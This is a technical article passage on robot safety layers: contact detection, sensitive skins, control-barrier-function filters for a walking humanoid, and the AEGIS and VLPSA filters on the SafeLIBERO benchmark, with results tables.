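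The protection is weakest for the sharpest tools, because a blade that cuts with little force can enter the skin before the torque at any joint crosses its threshold. A cut a few millimeters deep may be minor on a forearm but serious at the eye or throat. These tests also used one light arm with good torque sensors, which few cheap robots have.

### Cheap arms and learned detectors

Many arms that researchers now use with learned controllers have no torque sensors. Their software estimates torque from motor current, and friction in the gears can hide a light touch. In *CoPRE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the torques in such an arm when it is touching nothing. As with the momentum observer, a gap between the predicted and observed torque indicates contact.

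The network learns only from recordings of free motion, so nobody has to collect examples of collisions. It never receives the last three measurements, which cover 60 to 100 milliseconds, because contact changes them and the network could then predict the disturbed torque as if it were normal. The software then gives less weight to joints with noisy readings and raises the alarm after three suspicious samples in a row.

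Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a low-cost ARX arm and on the right arm of a Unitree G1, which stood under the control of a learned balance program. Each arm pushed stacks of books 45 times at 2 to 6 centimeters per second. The table gives the share of pushes that each method detected on the G1 within half a second:

| Force needed to move the books | Physics model of the arm | Earlier learned method | CoPRE |
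|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 N | 22% | 0% | 56% |
| 2.5 N | 22% | 19% | 85% |
| 3.5 N | 56% | 0% | 85% |
| 4.5 N | 44% | 26% | 85% |
| 5.5 N | 67% | 37% | 100% |

On the ARX arm, CoPRE detected 74 percent of pushes and the other two methods detected none. That comparison depends heavily on the threshold rule, which allowed no false alarms on the calibration recordings. When those recordings contained only the pushing motion, the earlier learned method detected every 5.5-newton push. After the researchers added a recording of varied motions, its threshold rose to about two and a half times the previous value, and it detected nothing. CoPRE's threshold changed by less than 8 percent.

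A learned controller makes this problem worse because it can produce motions that nobody recorded for calibration. If an unfamiliar object leads a VLA into an unusual movement, the detector may raise false alarms. These are safe in themselves, but an owner who tires of them may turn the sensitivity down. On the ARX arm, allowing false alarms for up to 1 percent of the calibration time raised detection from 74 to 96 percent, but it also raised the share of time spent in false alarm during new free motions from 3 to 12 percent.

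CoPRE is also slow. Its success rate on the G1 fell from 82 to 21 percent when only detections within a tenth of a second counted. Part of the delay comes from the test, since force builds up gradually when a hand moves at a few centimeters per second. But three samples 20 milliseconds apart take 40 milliseconds, about three times as long as the DLR arm needed in the chest test. At half a meter per second, a half-second delay would let the arm travel 25 centimeters. The method could keep a slow arm from tipping over a glass but could not soften a fast impact.

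### Bodies that give way

As the books show, light objects are hard to protect because the arm registers a contact only if the object pushes back hard enough, and a light object moves aside first. A one-kilogram kitten on a smooth floor might slide at about 4 newtons, so an arm with a 10-newton threshold would push it along undetected until it reached a wall. A wine glass would tip at a much smaller force. Curtains, hair and loose clothing barely resist until they catch on something, and by then the arm may be pulling on a person.

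Contact detection does not depend on recognition, but both can miss the same objects. A small, soft or transparent object is often hard for a camera to detect and may also be too light for the joints to register. Contact detection therefore protects people and heavy furniture much better than it protects pets and glassware.

### Sensitive skins

A sensor on the surface can detect a light touch without separating it from the torques that move the arm. Many robot skins are capacitive. They have a soft layer between two conductive ones, and pressure brings the conductive layers closer together, which changes the capacitance. Phan, Quek and colleagues (2011), in *Capacitive Skin Sensors for Robot Impact Monitoring*, found that such a sensor reduced impact forces and could detect and characterize collisions. A soft layer two centimeters thick also gives a robot moving at half a meter per second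 up to 40 milliseconds to react before the hard structure underneath reaches the person.

The main difficulty with sensitive skin is covering the whole robot, which has curved surfaces, moving joints and a great many points to monitor. Schmitz, Maiolino and colleagues (2011), in *Methods and Technologies for the Implementation of Large-Scale Robot Tactile Sensors*, built a capacitive skin from modules that fit non-flat surfaces. Each module reads its own small group of sensing points and sends the data over a shared cable, so the robot does not need a wire for every point. The skin still cannot sense contact in the gaps between modules or on tools and objects in the robot's hand.

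Some skins also detect things before contact. Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Tactile and Proximity Sensors as Observation Priors for Humanoid Collision Avoidance*, used dodgeball to study which sensors a humanoid needs on its upper body. They trained the robot by trial and error to avoid the ball and varied the coverage, type and range of the sensors. Raw proximity readings could replace an explicit estimate of the ball's position if the sensors' range was long enough. The robot learned faster with a few sensors that did not measure direction than with a dense set that did.

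The detection range a skin needs depends mostly on how fast the person is moving. Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 meters per second, reacts in 20 milliseconds and needs another 100 milliseconds to stop. It travels 3.5 centimeters, so a short-range skin is enough for a stationary object. If a hand approaches at 1.6 meters per second, it covers 19 centimeters in the same time, so the skin has to detect it from about 23 centimeters away. The range may also depend on the material, because a capacitive proximity sensor responds strongly to a human hand, which is full of water, and weakly to dry cardboard or thin plastic.

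Factories have long used pressure-sensitive mats and bumpers as rated safety devices. The division of labor that would suit the Neuromeka monitor would also work here, with a learned policy using proximity readings to slow the robot early and rated pads stopping it.

### Telling a collision from a task

Haddadin and colleagues divide the handling of a collision into phases. A robot can detect a contact, locate it and measure its force without any knowledge of the situation, but it has to recognize the situation to decide whether the contact was accidental or intended.

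Their 2008 system used force in place of that knowledge. A moderate push slowed the arm along its path, and a stronger one moved it backward, so a worker could hold the robot off and then let it continue. Above a threshold, the software treated the push as a collision and the arm went limp. This works for a cooperative adult who knows the rule. But the software would treat a gentle collision with a small child as cooperation, and the arm would resume its path as soon as the resistance ended.

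A second approach distinguishes contacts by where they occur. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) runs a momentum observer beneath a learned controller that chooses movements from camera images. The observer estimates the total external torque from both expected forces at the gripper and unexpected contact along the arm. A force sensor at the wrist usually measures the gripper forces directly, so the software can separate the two. The robot can then press on its work while still detecting contact at its elbow. However, a hand caught under the gripper produces a force where the system expects one, so only a separate limit on that force would protect the hand.

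A held object can also register as a collision. In one of the 2017 experiments, the researchers attached a 2.4-kilogram mass to the arm without entering its weight in the software, and the observer correctly estimated a downward force of about 23.5 newtons. A robot that has just picked up a bag of flour produces the same signal as one with someone leaning on its hand. The software therefore has to detect when a grasp has succeeded and account for the object's weight. If the weight is wrong, the arm may raise a false alarm, or sink when it goes limp.

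An arm can also detect a collision through an object it is holding. In a demonstration by Zhu and colleagues, the ARX arm was putting down a block when the block touched a cup. CoPRE detected the contact, and the arm backed off and put the block elsewhere. With the earlier learned method, the arm kept going and knocked the cup over. This was a single demonstration with a rigid block. A sponge or a bunch of flowers would transmit much less force, and nobody has yet tested how well the detector works when the weight in the hand changes.

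The gripper's squeeze does not reach the arm's joints, because the two fingers push on the object with equal and opposite forces that cancel before the wrist. The arm's observer therefore gives the same reading whether the fingers are holding a tennis ball or crushing a kitten of the same weight. A sensor in the fingers can measure the squeeze, but the safe force depends on what the robot is holding.

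## A walking humanoid among obstacles it was not trained on

An arm that detects a collision has already hit something, but a robot that walks through rooms needs to avoid collisions, so its safety layer has to work from which parts of the space are occupied. In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models*, Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026) ran the same learned controller with and without such a layer, among objects unlike those it was trained on.

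Their robot was a Unitree G1, the same model that Ding and colleagues put behind a light curtain. Five times a second, a neural network takes in the goal's position and readings from a laser scanner and a downward-facing depth camera, and outputs a walking velocity. A second learned program turns that velocity into joint movements 50 times a second.

The network learned to navigate by trial and error in simulated buildings. It has no map and no list of object names, although its vision component learned to sort surfaces into ground, obstacle, stair and ramp. On the physical robot, it climbed 10 meters to another floor and completed a 100-meter outdoor route without hitting anything. The simulated obstacles included railings and floating objects, but real buildings contain shapes missing from the simulation. To handle those, the researchers placed a safety filter between the two programs.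 The filter changes the walking velocity whenever that velocity would bring the robot too close to something.

### The barrier condition

The filter relies on a control barrier function, h, which assigns every state the robot can be in a number that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines the safe set as all states where h is at least zero. A safety filter has to make this set forward invariant, which means that a robot that starts inside it never leaves.

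In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo worked out when a set has this property. Let ḣ be the rate at which h changes over time. For a smoothly varying motion, the set is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every point where h = 0, so that a robot at the edge is never moving outward. This condition places no limit on the robot anywhere else, so it gives a filter no reason to slow the robot before the edge. Some later methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which is too strict, because the robot could then never move closer to any obstacle. The modern condition lies between the two:

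ḣ ≥ −α × h.

The engineer chooses α, a positive number. When the robot is far from danger, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. The permitted rate of approach shrinks with h, and at h = 0 the condition becomes Nagumo's.

Take a robot walking straight toward a wall, and let h be the clearance in meters. If the robot walks at speed v, the clearance shrinks at that speed, so ḣ = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α × h. Compton and colleagues set α to 0.75. If the controller keeps commanding 1 meter per second, the filter does the following:

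| Clearance | Highest permitted speed | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.50 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.33 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| 0.40 m | 0.30 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.08 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

The filter does not change the command until the clearance falls to 1.33 meters. The clearance then halves about every 0.9 seconds. It is 63 centimeters after one second, 30 after two and 7 after four, and in theory it never reaches zero. With a larger α the filter intervenes later. At α = 3 it would not slow the robot until the wall was 33 centimeters away.

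The condition also applies outside the safe set. If an error puts the robot 10 centimeters past the edge, h is −0.1 and the condition requires ḣ to be at least 0.075, so the robot must back away at 7.5 centimeters per second or more. Ames and colleagues stress this property because noise and modeling errors will sometimes push a real robot past the edge.

In a room the robot can also go around things, so the filter has to choose among many permitted velocities. It picks the one closest to the original command by solving a small optimization problem called a quadratic program:

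minimize |v − v_des|², subject to ∇h · v ≥ −α × h.

The commanded velocity is v_des, and ∇h is the slope of h, which points in the direction where safety increases fastest. Suppose the controller commands 1 meter per second straight ahead, and h = 0.4 because of an obstacle ahead and to the right. The direction away from the obstacle is 0.8 backward and 0.6 to the left. At the commanded velocity, the robot would approach the obstacle at 0.8 meters per second, but the limit is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. The smallest change that meets the limit is to add 0.5 meters per second directly away from the obstacle, which subtracts 0.4 from the forward speed and adds 0.3 to the left. The robot now walks forward at 0.6 and left at 0.3 meters per second, which takes it past the obstacle.

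### One function for a whole room

For a single wall, h can be the clearance. A room full of chairs needs one function that covers every obstacle. The distance to the nearest obstacle does this, but it has sharp ridges where its slope changes abruptly. In a corridor with 2 meters of free width, the distance rises steadily from the left wall to the middle and then falls toward the right wall, so the slope reverses exactly in the middle. The direction of the filter's correction depends on the slope, so even a small map error can give a robot near the middle opposite corrections from one moment to the next. In simulations by Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, filters built on the distance function made the robot's path oscillate.

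Their alternative resembles a rubber sheet pinned to the floor along the edge of every obstacle and inflated from below. The height of the sheet is h. It is zero at the obstacles and curves smoothly over the free space between them. Mathematically, h is the solution of Poisson's equation,

Δh = f in the free space, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface.

Here Δh is the sum of the second derivatives of h in each direction, which measures how the sheet curves. The engineer chooses f, which must be negative for the sheet to bulge upward.

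In the corridor, the solution is a parabola. If x is the distance from the left wall and the sheet has a slope of 1 at both walls, then h = x × (1 − x/2). The slope is zero in the middle, so the filter does not interfere with a sideways step there, and its resistance increases gradually toward either wall. Half a meter from the left wall, h is 0.375 and the slope is 0.5, so the robot may approach the wall at 0.75 × 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.56 meters per second, compared with 0.38 under the distance function. Ten centimeters from the wall, the two functions allow almost the same speed.

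Bahati and colleagues prove that this works for obstacles of nearly any shape, provided the free space is bounded and connected, f is negative and sufficiently smooth, and sharp corners are rounded off. The solution is then positive everywhere in the free space, and its slope is never zero at an obstacle's surface. The filter needs a nonzero slope there to determine which direction leads away from the obstacle.

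Compton and colleagues get from laser points to a filtered command in the following steps:

1. The software removes points that belong to the floor and drops the rest onto a flat grid of 5-centimeter cells.
2. It enlarges every occupied area by the robot's radius, so that it can treat the robot as a single point.
3. It finds the boundary of the enlarged areas and solves Poisson's equation on the free cells.
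4. It reads off the value and slope of h at the robot's position and solves the quadratic program.

A ladder, a child and the folded pushchair are all occupied cells in this calculation. Computing time depends little on the number of objects, because the whole room produces one function and one constraint. On a desktop graphics processor, Bahati and colleagues solved the equation on a 120 by 120 grid in 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds. Their complete system, including the camera processing, updated h about ten times a second.

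The method of Bahati and colleagues also lets engineers treat categories of object differently. They can give h a different slope at each obstacle's surface, which changes how strongly the filter steers around it. *Safe-SAGE* (2026) sets the slope according to the object's class. If its detector failed to recognize an object, the robot would presumably still avoid it, though perhaps in a different way, because h is zero on the surface of every obstacle, recognized or not. This is much safer than avoiding only the objects that a detector draws boxes around.

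### Ladders and hanging tubes

Compton and colleagues set up three arrangements of obstacles in a laboratory. One had solid, convex shapes like those in the training simulation. One had two ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out of them. In the third, the researchers deliberately chose a hard case and hung thin cardboard tubes at head height, where they return very few laser points. They selected ten pairs of start and goal positions, used the same ten in every arrangement, and had the robot walk each one with the filter off and with it on:

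| Obstacles | Runs with a collision, filter off | Runs with a collision, filter on | Mean time to goal, filter off | Mean time to goal, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar shapes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Ladders with protruding tubes | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 s | 11.0 s |
| Thin hanging tubes | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.5 s | 6.9 s |

The robot reached its goal in all 60 runs, including the six in which it hit something, so counting only arrivals would not have revealed any problem with the unfiltered controller.

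The filter and the network use the same laser scanner, so the filter had no better view of the tubes. The collisions may be due to the way the network receives the scan, as an image with pixels one degree wide. At 3 meters one degree spans about 5 centimeters, so a thin tube may fill only a column or two of pixels. A network that has learned to tolerate missing and noisy pixels may give such a column little weight. The filter instead requires the robot to keep away from any cell that contains enough points to count as occupied.

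Ten runs are too few to show that the filter is reliable. If the true collision rate were 26 percent, a robot would complete ten runs without a collision about one time in 20. Pooling the 20 filtered runs among unfamiliar obstacles lowers that figure to about 14 percent. The evidence that the filter helps at all is stronger. All six collisions occurred with the filter off. If the filter made no difference, each collision would have been equally likely with it on or off, and that would happen only one time in 64.

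The same numbers give a rough estimate of the hedge. If the six runs that ended in a collision would have done so again with the filter off, the filter prevented six failures out of six. With so few runs, the true hedge could still be as low as 61 percent.

With the filter, the robot took nearly 50% longer to reach the goal among the ladders, and its times varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 5.8 seconds instead of 1.7. Among familiar shapes, where the filter had no collision to prevent, the robot took 0.8 seconds longer, which is well within the normal variation.

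Comparisons like this are rare. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned safety filter on the same model of humanoid but reports no collision counts from the physical robot. The filter keeps only the nearest laser point in each of 64 directions. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) reports 180 physical runs with and without a filter that uses only a color camera. The filter reduced collisions in most cases, but occasionally more runs exceeded the time limit because it slowed the robot in crowded areas. That filter is a neural network trained in simulation, so unfamiliar objects could mislead both it and the controller it supervises.

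### From a proof to a walking robot

The proof that the robot never leaves the safe set covers a simplified robot that moves exactly as commanded. A humanoid lags behind its commands because it has to shift its weight before it can change speed. Bahati and colleagues ran the same filter on a four-legged Unitree Go2 and on a G1 humanoid. On the Go2, which follows velocity commands closely, h stayed positive throughout. On the G1, the lag made h briefly negative, which means the robot left the safe set, although it hit nothing.

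Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, extend the proof to the full robot, provided the walking program corrects its velocity errors fast enough compared with α. They also add a margin to the barrier condition to absorb some of the error. But nobody has the necessary bounds for a learned walking program, so they suggest starting with cautious settings and adjusting them until the robot performs adequately. The engineer is then relying on trials, and uses the theorem mainly to work out which settings to change.

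α determines how much delay the robot can tolerate. Suppose the robot approaching a wall at 1 meter per second takes half a second to respond to a change in its command. At α = 0.75, the filter starts reducing the commanded speed 1.33 meters from the wall, and the robot begins to slow at 0.83 meters. At α = 3, the filter starts at 0.33 meters, and the robot hits the wall at full speed before the first correction takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) explains why checking the condition at the robot's current position is inadequate when there is a delay. The command will take effect half a second later, so the filter has to predict where the robot will be then and check the condition there.

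The simplified robot can also move in any direction at any speed. In the example with the obstacle ahead and to the right, the filter commanded a sidestep of 0.3 meters per second, but the walking program on Compton's robot limits sidesteps to 0.25. At that limit, the robot approaches the obstacle at 0.33 meters per second instead of the permitted 0.30. The error is small here, but it grows when the filter needs a large correction in a direction where the robot is slow.

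The proof does not cover balance. Without the filter, Compton's robot fell in 8.3 percent of simulated runs to goals on a different floor, most likely on stairs and ramps. A filter that changes only the walking velocity cannot keep a falling robot upright, and an abrupt correction, like an abrupt stop, could make one fall.

Moving obstacles require an additional term, because h at a fixed point falls as something approaches. Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second, and h is again the clearance. The condition becomes v ≤ 0.75 × h − 1.6. The robot has to stop when the person is 2.13 meters away and must be backing away at 0.85 meters per second or more when they are 1 meter apart. Without the additional term, the filter would let the robot walk toward the person at up to 0.75 meters per second at that distance. Compton and colleagues' printed condition omits this term,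 and their tests did not include obstacles that walked around.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested moving obstacles by rolling dodgeballs at a Go2. They compared a filter that corrects each command as it comes, which is the type that Compton and colleagues adopted, with a planner that looks several steps ahead, and with the two combined. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot avoided every ball:

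| Balls | Filter alone | Planner alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 1.0 m/s | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One at 1.5 m/s | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Two at 1.0 m/s | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Three at 1.5 m/s | 50% | 70% | 80% |

The filter alone reacted too late and demanded faster movements than the robot could make. The planner alone started moving early but updated too slowly. On the G1, with a yoga ball rolling at 1.1 meters per second, the filter succeeded in every trial, alone and with the planner. Since people walk at about 1.6 meters per second, the dodgeball results suggest that a filter of the type Compton and colleagues used would often fail to move the robot out of a person's way. An adult normally steps aside, but a toddler or a dog may not.

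A robot can also stay safe but never reach its goal. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (Bena, Bahati and colleagues, 2025) describes points where the controller's pull toward the goal and the filter's push away from an obstacle cancel out, so the robot stands still. This can happen when the goal is directly behind a wide obstacle. It never happened in Compton's 60 runs, perhaps because the network has a memory and can try another route. In a home, a robot stuck in a doorway would be a hazard during a fire.

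### Glass

All of this depends on an accurate occupancy map, and glass is the most familiar source of error. Laser light passes through a pane or reflects at an angle, so the map marks the cells where the glass stands as free, which could also happen on FreeMove's map. In one trial, Compton and colleagues covered a glass door and a window with cardboard because the robot might otherwise have tried to walk through them.

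The filter cannot make up for the network's failures with glass, since both use the same scanner. If one in ten of the network's failures involved glass, the filter could catch at most 90 percent of them overall.

In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the map. Their wheeled robot carried a Livox Mid-360, the same scanner as Compton's G1, through nine scenes with glass doors, partitions and balustrades. Without a repair, its planned path crossed glass in two of the six scenes they illustrate. Their software uses a neural network to outline the glass in a camera image, finds the frame around it in the laser points, and adds a flat wall to the map. The best version marked 85 percent of the glass at least once. Within 2 meters of the robot, the current map contained 89 percent of the glass when measured in 1-meter cubes and 81 percent in half-meter cubes. Compton's filter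 uses 5-centimeter cells, so it would need the glass placed much more precisely.

The repair also makes the layer depend on recognition. It still misses any pane that the network does not identify as glass, and the method assumes flat, nearly vertical panes, so it would not cover a glass coffee table. Adding another sensor instead would keep the layer independent of recognition. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) reviews systems that add ultrasonic sensors, sonar or cameras that measure the polarization of light. Sound reflects well off glass, so an ultrasonic sensor can detect it without identifying it. The readings are coarse but sufficient for stopping a robot.

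### Space without laser points

The problem with glass is one case of a more general weakness. The mapping method of Yamaguchi and colleagues marks a cell as occupied if laser points have fallen into it and as free otherwise, so space the scanner cannot reach counts as free. FreeMove instead treats hidden space as occupied if a person could have entered it. That is practical with eight fixed cameras around one arm, but a walking robot has hidden space on every side, behind each door and sofa, and would hardly move under that rule.

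*OcclusionCBF* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a filter predicts where a hidden obstacle could be if it came out of the unobserved space, and keeps the robot in positions from which it can still avoid the obstacle. The guarantee requires a known top speed for the obstacle, so, as with the separation formula, the designer has to decide whether to plan for a walking adult or a running child.

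Even an object in plain view may return too few laser points to register on the map. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared maps with footage from an overhead camera. When they marked only the cells that contained a laser point in the latest scan, the map covered 47 percent of the cells occupied by stationary objects and 11 percent of those occupied by a rolling ball. Their full method adds weight to clusters of neighboring points, builds up confidence over time, and requires strong evidence before it changes a cell from free to occupied or back. It covered 100 percent of the stationary objects and 98 percent of the ball. But because the method favors clusters, it gives less weight to isolated points, which may be all that a thin cable produces. The hanging tubes were thick enough to register. Nobody has measured how thin an object can be before the filter loses it, and testing that would reveal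 more about the filter's limits than more runs with the same tubes.

Confidence in a cell also fades when no new points arrive. If someone stands between the robot and a stool for long enough, the stool disappears from the map, and the robot could back into it after the person leaves.

The scanner's position creates further blind spots. *REASAN* (2025) describes a four-legged robot with a scanner above its head that avoided obstacles as low as 34 centimeters but could not detect one 30 centimeters high. A crawling baby or a sleeping dog could be lower than that. The same robot fell when a small box hanging from a rod approached quickly from behind. The robot in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) had a different kind of blind spot, because its navigation map came from cameras that did not cover its sides. Its designers therefore added a simple filter that works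 directly on laser points and slows the robot as it nears an obstacle.

### The floor, and where it ends

The filter removes the floor before it builds its map, and it can also remove low objects, such as the pushchair lying flat. In *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) laid out several objects for a G1 and built a height map from laser data. A box stood out, a bottle was hard to distinguish from the noise in the ground, and a phone did not show up. Stepping on a bottle may be worse for a two-legged robot than hitting a chair.

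A drop in the floor is even more dangerous. At the top of a staircase, nothing beyond the edge rises above floor level, so the cells there count as free. Compton's robot relies on its network and downward-facing camera to deal with edges, and it avoided cliff edges on the outdoor route. But the filter acts after the network and can override it. If the robot in the earlier example had been walking along a platform with the edge on its left, the filter would still have replaced the straight path with a sidestep to the left, because its map would have shown free space there.

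The designers could mark cells with no floor as occupied, and the same equation would then keep the robot away from the edge. But the robot could no longer go downstairs unless the software could tell a staircase from a drop. Being able to use stairs is a main reason to give a robot legs, so some recognition seems unavoidable.

The flat map works well for hanging objects. A tube at head height and a box on the floor both block the cells beneath them, so it doesn't matter which part of the robot would hit them. But the map also rules out ducking under an overhang or placing just a foot in the open space below a table, even where the robot could do so. Compton and colleagues note that the filter could block routes the network considers passable, although they did not observe this.

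The map also represents the robot as a circle. Bena and colleagues replace the circle with the robot's outline, which changes as the robot turns, so that a long, narrow robot can walk through a gap lengthwise. Neither version keeps an arm from hitting something when it reaches beyond the circle or outline, for example to put a cup on a shelf. Compton and colleagues leave protecting the whole body to future work, but *VLPSA* already applies the Poisson method in three dimensions to every segment of a fixed arm.

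## Two safety filters on the same manipulation model: AEGIS and VLPSA

A safety filter can treat a walking robot as a circle and keep that circle away from everything, but this doesn't work for a robot arm at a crowded table. The hand can clear a wine glass while the forearm knocks the glass over, an object in the hand can also hit things, and the arm has to touch at least one object to do its task.

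Two research teams have built safety filters, AEGIS and VLPSA, on top of the same VLA, π0.5. AEGIS, the filter in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), protects one obstacle that a vision-language model has picked out by name. VLPSA protects everything that occupies space except the objects the task requires the robot to touch. The filters also differ in how much of the robot they protect. Both use a control barrier function, which lowers the permitted approach speed as the clearance shrinks.

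### AEGIS: one named obstacle

When a task begins, the vision-language model GLM-4.5V receives the instruction and a picture from an external camera. It is prompted to name the most critical obstacle other than the robot. It may answer only with a name that includes color and type, such as "red milk carton", preferably one from a predefined list.

GroundingDINO, an open-vocabulary detector, then searches the picture for an object matching that name, and the software keeps only the highest-scoring box. The software converts the depth readings inside the box into 3D points, and a second camera behind the scene adds points from the obstacle's far side. The software then drops points outside the workspace, discards the 20 percent farthest from their center, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.

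It then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points. Another ellipsoid, with half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 centimeters, represents the gripper. Ellipsoids make distances easy to calculate but fit most objects loosely. The smallest ellipsoid around a milk carton 7 centimeters wide and 20 tall rises about 7 centimeters above the carton. Discarding the farthest points can make the ellipsoid too small. On a wine bottle, one of the test obstacles, those points lie mostly on the neck and around the base, so the tip of the neck may stick out.

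The software measures clearance by placing a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and tilting it until the gap h between the plane and the obstacle's ellipsoid is as large as possible. AEGIS limits the approach speed to 10 × h per second, so a gripper moving straight at the obstacle at 0.2 meters per second does not slow down until it is 2 centimeters from the obstacle's ellipsoid.

This calculation takes about a third of a millisecond, but naming and locating the obstacle take much longer. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) ran a similar filter on a laptop, where naming the obstacle took 1.1 seconds and locating it took nearly half a second. AEGIS does both only once, at the start, so if somebody moves the obstacle afterward, the ellipsoid stays where the obstacle used to be.

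### VLPSA: all occupied space

VLPSA starts from an occupancy map. On the physical robot, the map covers a cube 1.5 meters on a side, divided into 1-centimeter cells, and uses data from two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. The software raises a cell's probability of being occupied when a sensor detects a point in it, and lowers that probability when a sensor measures something behind the cell. Like FreeMove, VLPSA uses the joint angles to remove the robot's arm from the map, and it adds a 2-centimeter margin for timing and calibration errors. Depth readings are also unreliable around the arm's outline in each sensor's view, so the software ignores that sensor's readings there but keeps the other sensors' readings.

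Solving Poisson's equation on this map gives one barrier function for the whole scene. The function gives a value at a single point, but an arm is a continuous surface, so *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) checks a limited number of sample points along the whole arm. Every point on the arm's surface is less than a distance ε from one of these samples. The filter enlarges every obstacle by ε and keeps the samples out of the enlarged obstacles. Each sample therefore stays at least ε from every real obstacle, so no point on the arm can touch one.

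A larger ε requires fewer samples but closes more gaps. With ε at 10 centimeters, 30 samples covered the arm, but any gap narrower than 20 centimeters disappeared from the map. At 5 centimeters, the arm needed 121 samples.

Each sample puts one limit on the speeds of the arm's seven joints. The filter then finds the joint speeds that follow the VLA's planned path as closely as the limits allow. Six joints are enough to place a hand in any position and orientation, so the seventh often lets the arm swing its elbow around a cup while the hand stays on course. AEGIS adjusts only the hand's motion and does not check where the elbow goes.

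When the robot grasps something, *VLPSA* adds samples on the surface of a box around the object, and the filter treats the object as an extension of the arm. A held object can shift, so the software first enlarges the box by the maximum distance the object might slip, then trims the parts that the sensors show are empty. It also removes the object from the map, because otherwise the robot would try to move away from what it was holding.

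Small cells are necessary for reaching between objects, but they make the equation slow to solve. VLPSA therefore covers the whole workspace with 3-centimeter cells and only the task area, a half-meter cube, with 1-centimeter cells. These are its timings for a workspace 2.4 meters on a side:

| Grid | Number of cells | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm everywhere | 512,000 | 6.5 ms |
| 1 cm everywhere | 13.8 million | 262 ms |
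| 3 cm everywhere, plus 1 cm in the task area | 637,000 | 8.5 ms |

A hand reaching in at 1 meter per second would move 26 centimeters between updates of the all-fine grid. With the two grids, the physical robot's software can solve the equation every time it rebuilds the map, 40 times a second.

The fine grid's solution falls to zero at the edge of its cube, even in open air, as if the cube had walls. The coarse grid marks a cell as occupied if any fine cell inside it is, so an object can appear up to 2 centimeters too large on each side. VLPSA uses the larger of the two solutions' values at each point. This is safe because neither grid marks occupied space as free, and it gives the arm the fine grid's precision near objects without the artificial walls.

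### What each proof requires

Under AEGIS's theorem, the gripper will not hit the named obstacle if it starts clear of it, both ellipsoids enclose what they represent, and there is "accurate safety assessment", meaning the software has picked out the right object. If the vision-language model identifies the wrong object, the filter can satisfy its constraint at every step while the arm knocks over the real hazard. The enclosure condition is also hard to reconcile with discarding a fifth of the points.

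VLPSA's theorem covers the whole arm and everything in the map, whether or not the robot recognizes it. The map must mark at least all the space that obstacles occupy, so a drinking glass that the sensors miss is outside the guarantee, as the glass door was for the walking robot. The arm must also follow the filtered speeds accurately, and a safe command must exist at every moment. There may be no safe command if an obstacle moves fast or approaches the base of the arm, which is bolted down.

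For a held object, the proof also assumes that the object stays fixed in the gripper, that the box contains it, and that the box is free of obstacles at the moment of the grasp. The last condition fails in nearly every pickup, because the object is resting on something. The barrier condition then pushes the object and the surface apart, and the guarantee holds only once they are clear. Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same gap in *WBAG*, which also protects the whole arm and the held object. Their proof holds before and after the grasp but not across it.

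### The comparison on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues created the SafeLIBERO benchmark because the objects in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, rarely get in the arm's way. They chose 16 tasks, four from each of LIBERO's suites. The Spatial suite varies the layout, Object varies the object to pick up, Goal varies the command, and Long chains several steps together. Each task has two scenarios, one with an everyday object near the target and one with an object blocking the path. Each of the 32 scenarios runs 50 times with the objects in different positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

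The VLPSA team ran π0.5 on all of them without a filter, with AEGIS, and with VLPSA. The simulator's simplified collision shapes can extend beyond the visible objects, so the team discounted contacts in which the visible shapes never met. The table also includes VLPSA without the samples on the held object:

| Filter | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
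| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held object unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, and the two were about equal on tasks completed without a collision. Most of VLPSA's advantage on collisions came from protecting the held object. Without that protection, VLPSA was less than 4 points ahead of AEGIS on collisions and far behind on collision-free completions.

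The robot hit nothing but failed to finish the task in 5 percent of episodes without a filter, 19 percent with AEGIS and 39 percent with VLPSA (the first column minus the last).

The averages hide large differences between suites:

| Suite | No collision, AEGIS | No collision, VLPSA | Completed safely, AEGIS | Completed safely, VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 70.5% | 89.8% | 59.8% | 66.5% |
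| Goal | 88.2% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| Object | 73.5% | 94.2% | 55.0% | 38.2% |
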